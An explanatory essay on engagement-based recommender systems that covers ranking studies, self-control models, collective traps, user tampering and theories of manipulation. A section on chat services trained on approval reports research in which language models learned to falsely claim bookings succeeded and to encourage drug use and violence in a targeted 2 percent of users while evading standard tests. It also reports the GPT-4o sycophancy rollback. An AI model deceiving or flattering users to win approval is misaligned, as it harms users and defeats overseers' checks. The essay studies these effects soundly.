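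Participants in this study liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more overall, though critics of engagement ranking sometimes cite the study as if users had rejected the algorithm. The algorithm's posts made them happier as well as angrier. It failed on politics, where it picked posts that participants wanted less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the service with the ranked feed.

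The researchers captured each feed only at particular moments, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The newest-first list also reflects more than users' deliberate choices, since people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. According to the supplement to a 2023 draft by Milli and colleagues, an average of 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both lists, which would make the two rankings look more alike than they were on the remaining posts.

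Milli and colleagues also made a new list for each person from the ten posts she most wanted, out of the roughly twenty she had rated. These lists contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Giving people the political posts they ask for might therefore leave them hearing less from their opponents.

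Later research suggests that this isn't inevitable. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, feeds that followed participants' stated preferences contained about as many posts from across the political spectrum as the feed that maximised engagement. Participants also said they wanted to see a range of political views. Otherwise, the feeds based on stated preferences had less in common with the engagement feed than a random ordering did. Both studies re-ranked a small, fixed pool of posts, so we can't predict from either what people would see if a platform searched all its posts for what they had asked for.

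### Replies that go against people's values

A more recent study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a wider gap using a more abstract measure. The researchers asked American users about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. They collected 715 people's feeds in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed. They then compared the order of each person's values with the order of values in the posts, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse).

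Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30. From among those posts, X's ranking promoted values that were, on average, slightly opposed to what people said they cared about (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second round of the study, the figure was slightly positive for Republicans and still clearly negative for Democrats.

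Epstein and colleagues think replies explain much of this. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but fit mattered much less when they replied, and the posts Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average. If people reply in order to disagree, and the company gives predicted replies a high weight, the ranking will show them more posts they disagree with. This would also explain the ragebait that X's former head of product described.

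Epstein and colleagues say nobody has yet tested this explanation causally. Their evidence on replies is also thin. They recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement. If that share applies to the 961, the finding about replies is based on about 65 replies.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) concedes that a person's values may not match the feed she wants. For example, a nurse who values caring for others above everything else may want to look at jokes after work. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people directly about each post.

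### People who keep watching after they want to stop

Measuring more accurately what a comment means would not help the man who found the right video about his tap at once and then watched nine more, because he behaved as if he wanted them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a user to a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. A kind host might refill the bowl when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

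Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it. If the item appeals, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The forward-looking self decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay whenever the impulsive self isn't engaged. They assume that the company's sole aim is to make its users better off, but that it can observe only how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from the company misreading users' behaviour.

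The tap is the simplest case. The man wants one video, and after each video there is a probability p that impulse carries him on to the next. He watches the first for certain, the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on, so the average number of videos is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

With p at 0.5 he watches 2 videos on average, and with p at 0.9 he watches 10. Now suppose that the first video is worth 12 to him, later ones are worth nothing, and the time each video takes would have been worth 1 to him elsewhere. His net benefit is then 12 minus the number of videos he watches. (The values are invented.)

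| Chance that he carries on after each video | Average number of videos | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.917 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −8, so he stops opening the app |

Every video after the first leaves the user worse off than if he had stopped. By Crook's definition, the app is adversarial towards him from the second video on, even though its owners mean well. If the company picks whatever keeps him watching longest, it will settle on 12 videos, the point where the app is worth nothing to him. If it goes any further, he quits. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero, with no sign of the drop in its earlier records.

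The full model also covers people who want more than one video. Let q be the probability, after each video, that the forward-looking self still wants another. Let v be the average value of a video while it does, and W what the time would be worth elsewhere. Then

average number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the videos he wants, and the second covers the ones he watches on impulse afterwards. In the tap example, q is 0. For a neighbour taking a plumbing course, q is 0.9 and p is 0. She also watches 10 videos on average, each worth 12 to her, and she gains 110 while he gains 2. The company sees a session of 10 videos in both cases.

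### When engagement is a good guide

If p is 0 for everything on the platform, people leave when they have had enough, and longer sessions are usually better ones, though padding is an exception. A repair channel that spreads one explanation over four videos keeps the man watching longer and gives him less for his time, even though he isn't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that maximises engagement can differ from the content that is best for users in only two ways: either it is more "moreish" (p is higher), or it holds people's interest for longer while each item is worth less.

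So engagement is a good guide when nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything on it is worth about the same to users. They also give a limit on how bad the result can be. If p is never above α, and the value of a video always lies within β of v₀, then choosing content by engagement costs a user at most

2β × (average number of videos in the feed that is best for her) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

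Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, every video is worth between 2.9 and 3.1, and time elsewhere is worth 1. If the best feed for a user has 10 videos and leaves her about 20 better off, she loses at most about 2.2 of that when the feed is chosen by engagement instead. A site with only short, plain repair videos might meet these conditions. A service that mixes repair videos, celebrity gossip and strangers' quarrels in one feed is much less likely to.

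Moreish content can be good for people. A well-edited lesson is both harder to stop watching and more useful than a dull one. When value and moreishness rise together, the user's benefit can at first grow with engagement and then fall. The company can't tell from the length of sessions where the fall begins.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking self's wishes as the person's real ones, and they assume that this self can judge in advance whether a visit will be worthwhile. If the man thought p was 0.9 when it was really 0.95, he would open the app expecting to gain 2 but would lose 8.

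### How much phone use people would rather avoid

Economists have tried to measure how much more people use platforms than they would choose to in advance. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020 and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

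They paid one randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour its members cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This suggests that use is partly habit, since cutting down now makes it easier to use less later.

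Another randomly chosen group got a tool for setting their own daily limits, which they mostly couldn't override on the spot. Using it was optional and unrewarded, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. They would have no reason to pay for it if they always used their phones as they intended.

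Allcott and colleagues combine these results in an economic model and estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, a 31 percent reduction, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because in the model giving in today also strengthens the habit. The estimate depends on simplifying assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. When participants predicted their own use, they underestimated it by only about 4 percent, so they were less mistaken than the man who takes 0.95 for 0.9.

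*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, stresses how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 for 13 percent. About 42 percent didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Participants were volunteers whose average age was 34, and the surveys walked them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so widespread.

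Neither treatment changed how any platform ranked its posts. The experiment is good evidence that many people use these apps more than they intend to, but it doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of having a phone within reach. People also told the researchers that they ate too much unhealthy food, which they can do without a recommender system.

### When somebody else is paying

In the model, the company errs because it can't see what its users want. But a company may also know what they want and have reason to do something else. Suppose an online marketplace knows exactly how much each of two kettles would benefit a shopper. The first has a benefit of 10 to her and would earn the marketplace a fee of 1. The second has a benefit of 8 and would earn a fee of 4, because its maker pays for promotion. If the marketplace ranks the kettles by benefit alone, the first wins by 10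 to 8. If it adds the fee to the benefit, the second wins by 12 to 11.

Advertising brings in a third party less directly. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes social media companies as aiming to keep people entertained because their advertising revenue depends on attention. This matters even if advertisers ask for nothing harmful. If each video carries one advertisement, the company earns more when the man with the tap can't stop watching.

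This argument about incentives is convincing, but the experiments described above don't measure the size of the effect. Milli and colleagues left advertisements out of the feeds they collected, and Allcott and colleagues didn't compare services with different sources of income. A subscription service may also want long sessions if it believes heavy users are more likely to renew. A useful study would compare the rankings one company gives to subscribers who see no advertisements with those it gives to everyone else.

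The interests of users and advertisers can also coincide. In a workshop that Milli and colleagues cite, 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that adding users' survey answers to the ranking can keep more users coming back, which a company that sells advertising also wants. The company has less reason to act on the surveys when doing so would reduce viewing time without bringing more users back.

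### Services people use because others do

A service can give each user exactly what she wants and still leave its users worse off as a group. Suppose everyone in a student's hall of residence arranges their social life on one app. If nobody used it, people would knock on each other's doors, and she would be content. Compared with that, she is £10 a month worse off when everyone, including her, uses the app. If she alone left, she would miss the parties and be £50 a month worse off, so it is rational for her to stay.

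She would pay up to £10 a month for the whole hall to give up the app together. But if an economist tried to value the app by asking her how much she would need to be paid to give it up alone, she would say £40, the difference between −10 and −50. That would suggest the app makes her £40 better off each month. This usual method takes other people's use as fixed, so it counts her protection from being left out as a benefit, even though the app caused the danger of being left out.

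In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested whether TikTok and Instagram made the college students who used them better off, in experiments where the students' answers had real consequences for them. Both platforms made students better off by the usual measure, but worse off once the researchers included the harm to people who don't use a platform. In the 2023 working paper, they report that large shares of each platform's active users would prefer it not to exist.

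College students may be an extreme case, because they live close together and care a lot about being included. An older person who uses Instagram to look at pictures of gardens may lose nothing if she or her neighbours leave. The trap also doesn't depend on the ranking. A better formula for choosing videos could make the student's evenings more pleasant without making it any easier for her to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues compare social media with luxury brands, where people may buy an expensive bag partly because others would look down on them without one.

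If people also draw one another into heavier use, traps would make self-control problems worse. Allcott and colleagues did not model such effects, but they expect that including them would increase the effect of self-control problems on total use.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Many economists would object that this gives too much weight to what people say. People give up nothing when they answer a survey, and they may choose answers that make them look good or that they think the researcher wants. If a man says in a survey that he wants more documentaries but watches football every night, his viewing is arguably better evidence of what he wants, because it takes time he could have spent on something else.

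The other part of the defence is that platforms depend commercially on people coming back, and people can leave. If a feed made its users miserable, they would switch to a competitor or spend their time offline. Companies test changes to their rankings and often check whether users return, so competition should correct the worst mistakes.

Some evidence supports this view. Users slightly preferred Twitter's ranking overall. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. People can overuse a platform and still be much better off for having it. The comparison is less reassuring if the estimates of users' gains hold other people's use fixed, because Bursztyn and colleagues found that doing so can make a loss look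 like a benefit.

The commercial argument proves less than it seems to. In the example of the tap, the man's net benefit falls from 11 to 0 as the number of videos rises from 1 to 12, yet he keeps coming back. His return shows only that he expects to be no worse off with the app than without it, not that the company has chosen well. In a collective trap, people return even though they would all gain from stopping together.

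Users' behaviour is also affected by the arrangement of posts it is used to evaluate. *Paper Skygest* (2026) reports that users of Paper Skygest, a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, were more likely to respond to posts shown nearer the top, a pattern it describes as common in recommender systems. If a company puts a post first and more people then click on it, some of those clicks reflect the post's position rather than users' preferences.

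Behaviour can also give conflicting evidence of what a user wants. People set limits on apps and give up money to keep those limits. When a woman scrolls until midnight and then locks the app for the following evening, a company that judges users' interests by their behaviour still has to decide which choice to count. Most rankings count the scrolling, which is much easier to record in large quantities.

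### Which disagreements data can settle

Researchers can establish that people's behaviour differs from their stated wishes, and roughly where. On Twitter in 2023, the two differed clearly over political posts and hardly at all over posts in general. But researchers cannot settle from surveys or logs which is the better guide to someone's interests when the two conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues assume it is the considered wish, and the 31 percent estimate is likewise based on treating people's advance plans as the standard. Plans can be wrong too, as when a man resolves to watch nothing this week, spends an hour laughing at old comedy sketches, and decides that the resolution was a mistake.

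Well-being might serve as an independent test, but the effects found so far are too small to settle much. The people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut down reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. The gain was mainly in their ability to concentrate, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. People who only got the limits gained less, and their gain could have been due to chance. These results count against both the idea that every minute people spend on an app is good for them and the idea that the apps were making the average participant miserable. Participants also had at most six weeks of lighter use, which is a short time to notice any improvement in their lives.

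Other experiments could answer more of the practical questions. To separate the effect of the ranking from ordinary weakness of will, a platform could randomly assign people to different rankings, offer everyone the same lockable usage limits, and see which ranking led more people to lock themselves out. To measure a trap, it would have to switch off the service for whole groups of friends, because a person who leaves while their friends stay experiences only the loneliness of leaving.

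Companies could also learn from records they already keep. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many people open the app as well as how long they stay. If a new ranking makes visits longer but fewer people come, it has probably made the feed harder to stop watching but less worthwhile. Short surveys after each visit would also help. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then starts to fall, that suggests the content is good but people find it hard to stop watching. Their simplest suggestion is to put a break in the feed. If someone who opens the app for one video closes it when a break appears after the fifth, he probably had what he came for after the first.

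## Whether a platform can change and manipulate its users without intending to

People's tastes change, partly because of what they see, and a platform's ranking determines much of what its users see. If users with certain tastes engage more than others, the software could move people towards those tastes without anyone planning it. Surveys and breaks in a feed can help a company find out what its users want, but this approach assumes that those wants were settled before anyone opened the app.

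### How changing someone's tastes can pay

Suppose a news app shows a woman one article a day, and its objective is the number of articles she opens. She opens local news half the time. She opens football transfer rumours only 40 percent of the time, but each rumour she sees raises the chance that she will open the next one by 2 percentage points, up to a limit of 80 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

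Software that predicts only her next response shows her local news every day, because 50 percent beats 40, and she opens 15 articles in a month. Software that plans for the whole month shows her rumours from the start. It falls slightly behind at first, by 0.3 of an article at most on average, but by the thirtieth day she has opened about 20 articles. For roughly the first three weeks, her expected totals after n days are

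local news: 0.5 × n

rumours: 0.4 × n + 0.01 × n × (n − 1)

The totals are equal at 11 days. Changing her taste therefore pays only if the objective covers more than 11 days.

The app might also have earned the extra clicks by finding better local stories. The objective counts clicks gained either way equally, so software that maximises it will use whichever method brings in more. The change may do her no harm, since people often pick up interests from friends and teachers, and she may enjoy football. But the software would choose the same articles even if the rumours made her irritable, as long as she kept opening them.

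A system that predicts only the next response has no incentive to change a user in ways that affect later responses, but it can still do so by accident. If the user had opened rumours 51 percent of the time at first, this system would have shown her rumours every day, and her chance of opening them would still have climbed to 80 percent.

An app can also improve its figures by changing who uses it. Suppose a company judges its model by how often it correctly predicts what people open. The model is right 80 percent of the time for half the users and 50 percent of the time for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 65 percent. If the app's choice of articles drives the second half away, accuracy rises to 80 percent, even though the model hasn't become better at predicting anyone.

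### How the incentive can come back

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied both kinds of change. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learning software doesn't respond to it. They found that the software can start responding to a hidden incentive when engineers change how they train it but keep the same objective.

Their clearest experiment is a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its points depend on that move and the previous one.

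| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always gains a program half a point now and loses it a full point in the next round. A program that cooperates every time averages 0, and one that defects every time averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained programs to maximise only their score in the current round, so the programs should have defected. A program that cooperated would be giving up points now to improve its own future conditions, much as a platform would if it showed someone rumours so that she would click on more of them later.

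With ordinary training, the programs almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to settings such as how fast each program learns. With this addition, the programs often cooperated, especially in large populations. A program that has been cooperating is in good conditions when the procedure compares scores, so the procedure tends to copy it, even though the program's own training is still based only on the current round.

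One method went wrong without selection among programs. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time because it attributed the good conditions produced by earlier cooperation to each new act of cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service in which seeing an article always increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who like the top article use the service more. Some change in the readers was therefore certain, but when the researchers added selection among 20 programs, predictions became accurate sooner, and both the readership and its interests changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the readership had usually shrunk to a single type of reader. The researchers tried moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one program's actions went to the next program. This largely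 solved the problem in the game but not in the news service.

These results concern selection and don't show that retraining alone restores the incentive, although they are sometimes read that way. Weekly retraining on new logs fits a model to whatever its users have become, and doesn't reward the model for having changed them. Selection resembles the trials in which companies compare versions of a feed. If the news company compared a version that showed rumours with one that showed local news, it would reject the rumours after a one-week test and adopt them after a one-month test. The engineers might never learn that the rumour version had won by changing people's tastes.

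### Recommenders that learned to change simulated people

The next two demonstrations used reinforcement learning with a long-run reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a precise definition of "user tampering". A recommender tampers with users if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. Under this definition, the news app that plans for a month is tampering, because it would show local news if rumours didn't raise her interest. The short-sighted app that increases her interest by accident is not tampering, because it would have shown her the same articles anyway.

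Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three news sources, one each from the left, centre and right. The software made 30 recommendations to each user. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on research into political polarisation, that seeing an article from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on articles from their own.

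With left-wing users, the software spent roughly the first quarter of the session determining their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, until the halfway point, and mainly left-wing articles after that. With right-wing users, it reversed the order of the articles. It had no means of polarising the centrist, so it recommended what he already liked.

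This can increase total clicks even if each article has a small effect. Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks (0.4 − 0.1). If 20 recommendations remain and all of them will be left-wing, the software makes up the loss as long as the article raises her chance of clicking on each by more than 1.5 percentage points. In this simulation, though, tampering didn't increase the software's rewards much. The software kept learning to polarise people even though a crude rule, which recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source, collected similar rewards.

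Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure and discourage the changes that recommenders cause in users' preferences. In their simulation, a person's taste is a direction on a circle, and she values an item more the more closely it matches that direction. People whose tastes lie in some parts of the circle choose more consistently, so a recommender gets more engagement from them. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved nearly everyone's tastes towards one region. A short-sighted recommender did the same, but less strongly.

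The researchers valued the items people chose by the tastes those people had at the time, the tastes they had started with, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They then trained another recommender to do well on all three measures.

| How the researchers valued people's choices | Short-sighted recommender | Long-run recommender | Long-run recommender trained on all three |
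|---|---|---|---|
| By their tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted one, but people ended up choosing things they would originally have considered slightly worse than nothing. The corrected version avoided this, but got 30 percent less engagement than the uncorrected long-run version. Carroll and colleagues describe its engagement as slightly lower, but a company would probably not consider the drop slight.

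A user's original tastes are a questionable standard for judging changes in taste, because a person who comes to love opera would count as damaged. Using the effects of random recommendations as the standard allows for some change, but nobody's tastes develop from a random feed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and present it as a cautious way to flag recommenders that deserve a closer look.

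In all these simulations, the researchers decided in advance how recommendations change people. The results show that common learning methods can find and use such an effect, but they can't show how strong the effect is in real people.

### Evidence from real feeds

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. There is better evidence for some parts of the argument. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changing what people saw altered their behaviour, moods, beliefs or preferences, and they note that YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendation. The phone use experiment by Allcott and colleagues also offers some support, since people who were paid to cut down still used the apps less after the payments ended. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues,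 the political posts that the ranking selected made readers feel slightly worse about their political opponents. But readers answered right after seeing the posts, so the study doesn't show that the feeling lasted.

None of this shows that a ranking system selected posts because of the changes they would cause. To find out whether a feed changes people, a company could give one group of users its usual ranking and another group a newest-first list for a year, then show both groups the same posts and compare their choices. To detect tampering, it would also need to compare its recommender with one trained on simulated users whose tastes never change. Both tests would need the company's cooperation.

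Carroll and colleagues propose an easier check: train a model on ordinary logs to forecast how people's tastes would change under a new recommender. In their simulation, the forecast overestimated the long-run recommender's combined score across the three measures, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. The forecast still ranked that recommender below the corrected one, which is the comparison a company would need before a launch.

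### Chat services trained on approval

A feed can only reorder what other people have posted, while a chatbot writes every sentence for the person reading it. Chat services don't mediate between groups of people as platforms do, but their owners can train the chatbots on a similar signal, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give an answer.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from users simulated by other language models. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama that had already had safety training. In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings to chatbots that admitted the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had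 succeeded. In another setting, users talked about their problems as they would to a therapist. When users approved of encouragement, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users respond in this way, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to use clues in the conversation to tell the two groups apart, and gave harmful encouragement only to the 2 percent. An invented example shows how averages can hide such targeting. Out of 1,000 users, 20 approve of sound advice 20 percent of the time and of harmful encouragement 90 percent of the time. For the other 980, the figures are 70 and 10 percent.

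| What the chatbot does | Approvals per 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 690 |
| Encourages everyone | 116 |
| Encourages only the 20 | 704 |

A manager who looked only at the total would see approval rise from 69.0 to 70.4 percent, which looks like a small improvement.

Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often failed to flag the trained models. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of it. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

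The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the models' behaviour did not depend on a distant payoff. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. A short horizon protects people from software that gains by changing their tastes over several weeks, but it gives little protection if a false or flattering answer earns approval immediately. The study used only simulated users, some of them implausible, as Williams and colleagues admit. They argue that this matters less because a model can learn to target a weakness that few people have.

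On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

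In OpenAI's tests before the release, the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. It had already said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

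The case shows that a trained system can come to please people in ways its owner doesn't want, and that this can look like success in a trial with users. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI gave only an early assessment, in which the use of ratings was one of several changes. OpenAI also did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people or changed anyone's lasting preferences.

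### From threats to nudges

A platform can change a user without manipulating them. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, consider software whose reward depends on what a person does next. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. If that action also serves the person's interests, the two are cooperating. To the extent that it doesn't, the software may gain by steering the person.

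Suppose a student has promised himself to stay off a social app until his exam on Thursday. On Tuesday evening his phone shows the message "Priya and 3 others have posted. See what you're missing." Priya is his closest friend, and she has posted. Someone at the company wrote the template a year ago. The software chose the template, Priya's name and the time because, after past notifications, people who had stayed away for two days were most likely to return when an evening message named a close friend. It is designed to maximize the number of people who open the app within ten minutes of a notification. The student opens the app and stays for 50 minutes.

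Burr and colleagues describe several ways software can get a person to act. The message to the student relies on a mental shortcut, the feeling that if friends are doing something he should be there too. Burr and colleagues give a similar example, in which a recommender uses social pressure to get someone to share a news story. The company could instead have used the other methods they describe. It could have coerced the student by threatening to delete his saved photographs unless he logged in that night, deceived him by saying that Priya had mentioned him when she hadn't, or offered him something he wanted, such as early tickets to a concert.

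Almost everyone would condemn the threat or the lie, and most would find the offer of tickets acceptable. The message about Priya is harder to judge because it is true, he can ignore it, and it may tell him something he would like to know.

### Four accounts of one notification

Many philosophers hold that nobody can manipulate by accident. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) summarises Noggle's 1996 account, on which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards that the manipulator himself accepts. An example would be a salesman who thinks fear should match the real danger, but frightens a customer into buying an alarm. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Graff notes that on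 this account the influence must be hidden on purpose.

On this kind of account, it is hard to identify anyone who manipulated the student through the notification. The company intended people to open the app, but that isn't enough, since a baker who puts bread in the window also intends people to come in. The person who wrote "See what you're missing" may have meant to make readers anxious, but she knew nothing about this student, his exam or Priya. Graff considers attributing the intention to the company, to individuals within it or to the software, and finds each option doubtful. Someone who accepts List and Pettit's argument that companies are agents will find it less doubtful that a company can have the intention, but would still have to show that this company aimed to weaken people's judgement, not just to bring them back.

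Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, defends a less demanding account in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*. He argues that manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator wants someone to do something and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons that person has to do it. The notification fits this description because the company wanted the student to open the app and chose messages by how many people responded, without checking whether they had good reason to. On this account, it doesn't matter that the message was true and not hidden. The account may be too broad, though, since much ordinary advertising is careless in the same way.

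In a separate chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour. He proposes that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, so technology can manipulate them if it makes the injustice possible. To apply this to the student, we would first have to decide whether the company had treated him unjustly.

*Manipulative Machines* (Pepp and colleagues, 2022) looks at the influence instead of anyone's state of mind. In the definition Graff quotes, behaviour counts as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have the influence in question. The software mentioned Priya because mentioning close friends tends to bring people back, so the notification meets this condition. If Priya had sent the student the same words herself, only because she was pleased with her photographs, they might have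 distracted him just as much, but that effect wouldn't explain why she sent them.

Graff objects that people often can't explain why a complex network produced a particular output. This is a serious problem for outsiders, but the company could learn a good deal without understanding the network's inner workings. It could retrain the software on simulated users who respond no more to a close friend's name than to a stranger's, and see whether it still named Priya. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this kind of comparison to define tampering. A harder problem is that the test can't show why the name works. People may return because they are anxious about being left out, or because they reasonably want to hear from their friends, and the software's objective counts both kinds of return.

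Graff asks whether the influence is wrongful and avoids the word "manipulation". He holds that influence is wrongful if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain, unless something outweighs the wrong. Autonomy here requires that a person can act for good reasons and that those reasons fit her wider plans and commitments. The notification threatens both. The student opens the app out of a passing fear, not a judgment that Priya's photographs matter tonight, and doing so conflicts with his plan to revise. The company could have refrained by holding the message until Friday.

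This account judges the company's practice as well as its effect on one person. A bored neighbour might welcome the same message, but the company would still be taking a predictable risk with people like the student. It is hard to say how much influence is normal. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, note that context and habit affect everyone's decisions, so it would be naive to compare app users with people who choose without any influence. They add that recommendations can support autonomy by filtering out irrelevant options. A message on Tuesday evening reminding the student of his exam would also exploit a weakness, his tendency to forget, but it would serve his own plan.

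The accounts differ further if a manager reads a report showing that the message works best on people who are trying to use the app less, and keeps the message for that reason.

| Account | The software selects the message | The manager knows why it works and keeps it | Priya writes it herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Probably not manipulation | Arguably manipulation | Not manipulation |
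| Carelessness | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation, if she thinks he would want to know |
| *Manipulative Machines* | Meets the condition | Meets the condition | Does not meet it |
| Graff | Wrongful risk | Wrongful risk, and harder to excuse | Not wrongful, as she could not foresee the harm |

An account based on intention suits cases like the manager's and matches how people ordinarily use the word "manipulation". But it allows a company that lets software choose to stay innocent of manipulation by not looking, because if nobody orders the report, nobody forms the intention. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the update, yet its pre-release checks included no test for it. OpenAI clearly didn't intend to fuel people's anger, so on the intention-based account it manipulated no one. On Klenk's and Graff's accounts, the missing test would itself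 be a ground for criticism.

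## Who is responsible when nobody chose the outcome

In the spring, someone on the fictional network asks why the mayor's brother-in-law won the contract to repave the market square. The post doesn't accuse anyone. People reply, the software shows the post to more of the town, and others write similar posts. By July about 300 people have posted or commented, mostly with remarks like "makes you wonder", and much of the town believes that the mayor takes bribes. But he had nothing to do with the contract. His wife runs a café on the square, and she loses £20,000 in trade before the story dies down.

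Nobody set out to harm the café, and few of the 300 did anything worse than gossip. The mayor's wife can still ask who caused her loss, who is to blame, who should explain it to her and who should pay. People use "responsible" for all four, but each question may have a different answer.

### Causing, blame, explanation and payment

The loss would have been smaller, or would not have happened, without the first writer, the people who replied, the software, and the engineers who gave replies a weight of 10. A neighbour also contributed by commenting, "This is nonsense, leave the man alone." The formula counts an angry defence as a reply, so her comment helped to spread the story.

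A person can help cause a harm without being to blame for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom someone is to blame for a harm if she caused it by acting faultily, for example recklessly or negligently. The neighbour was one of the causes, but she did nothing faulty.

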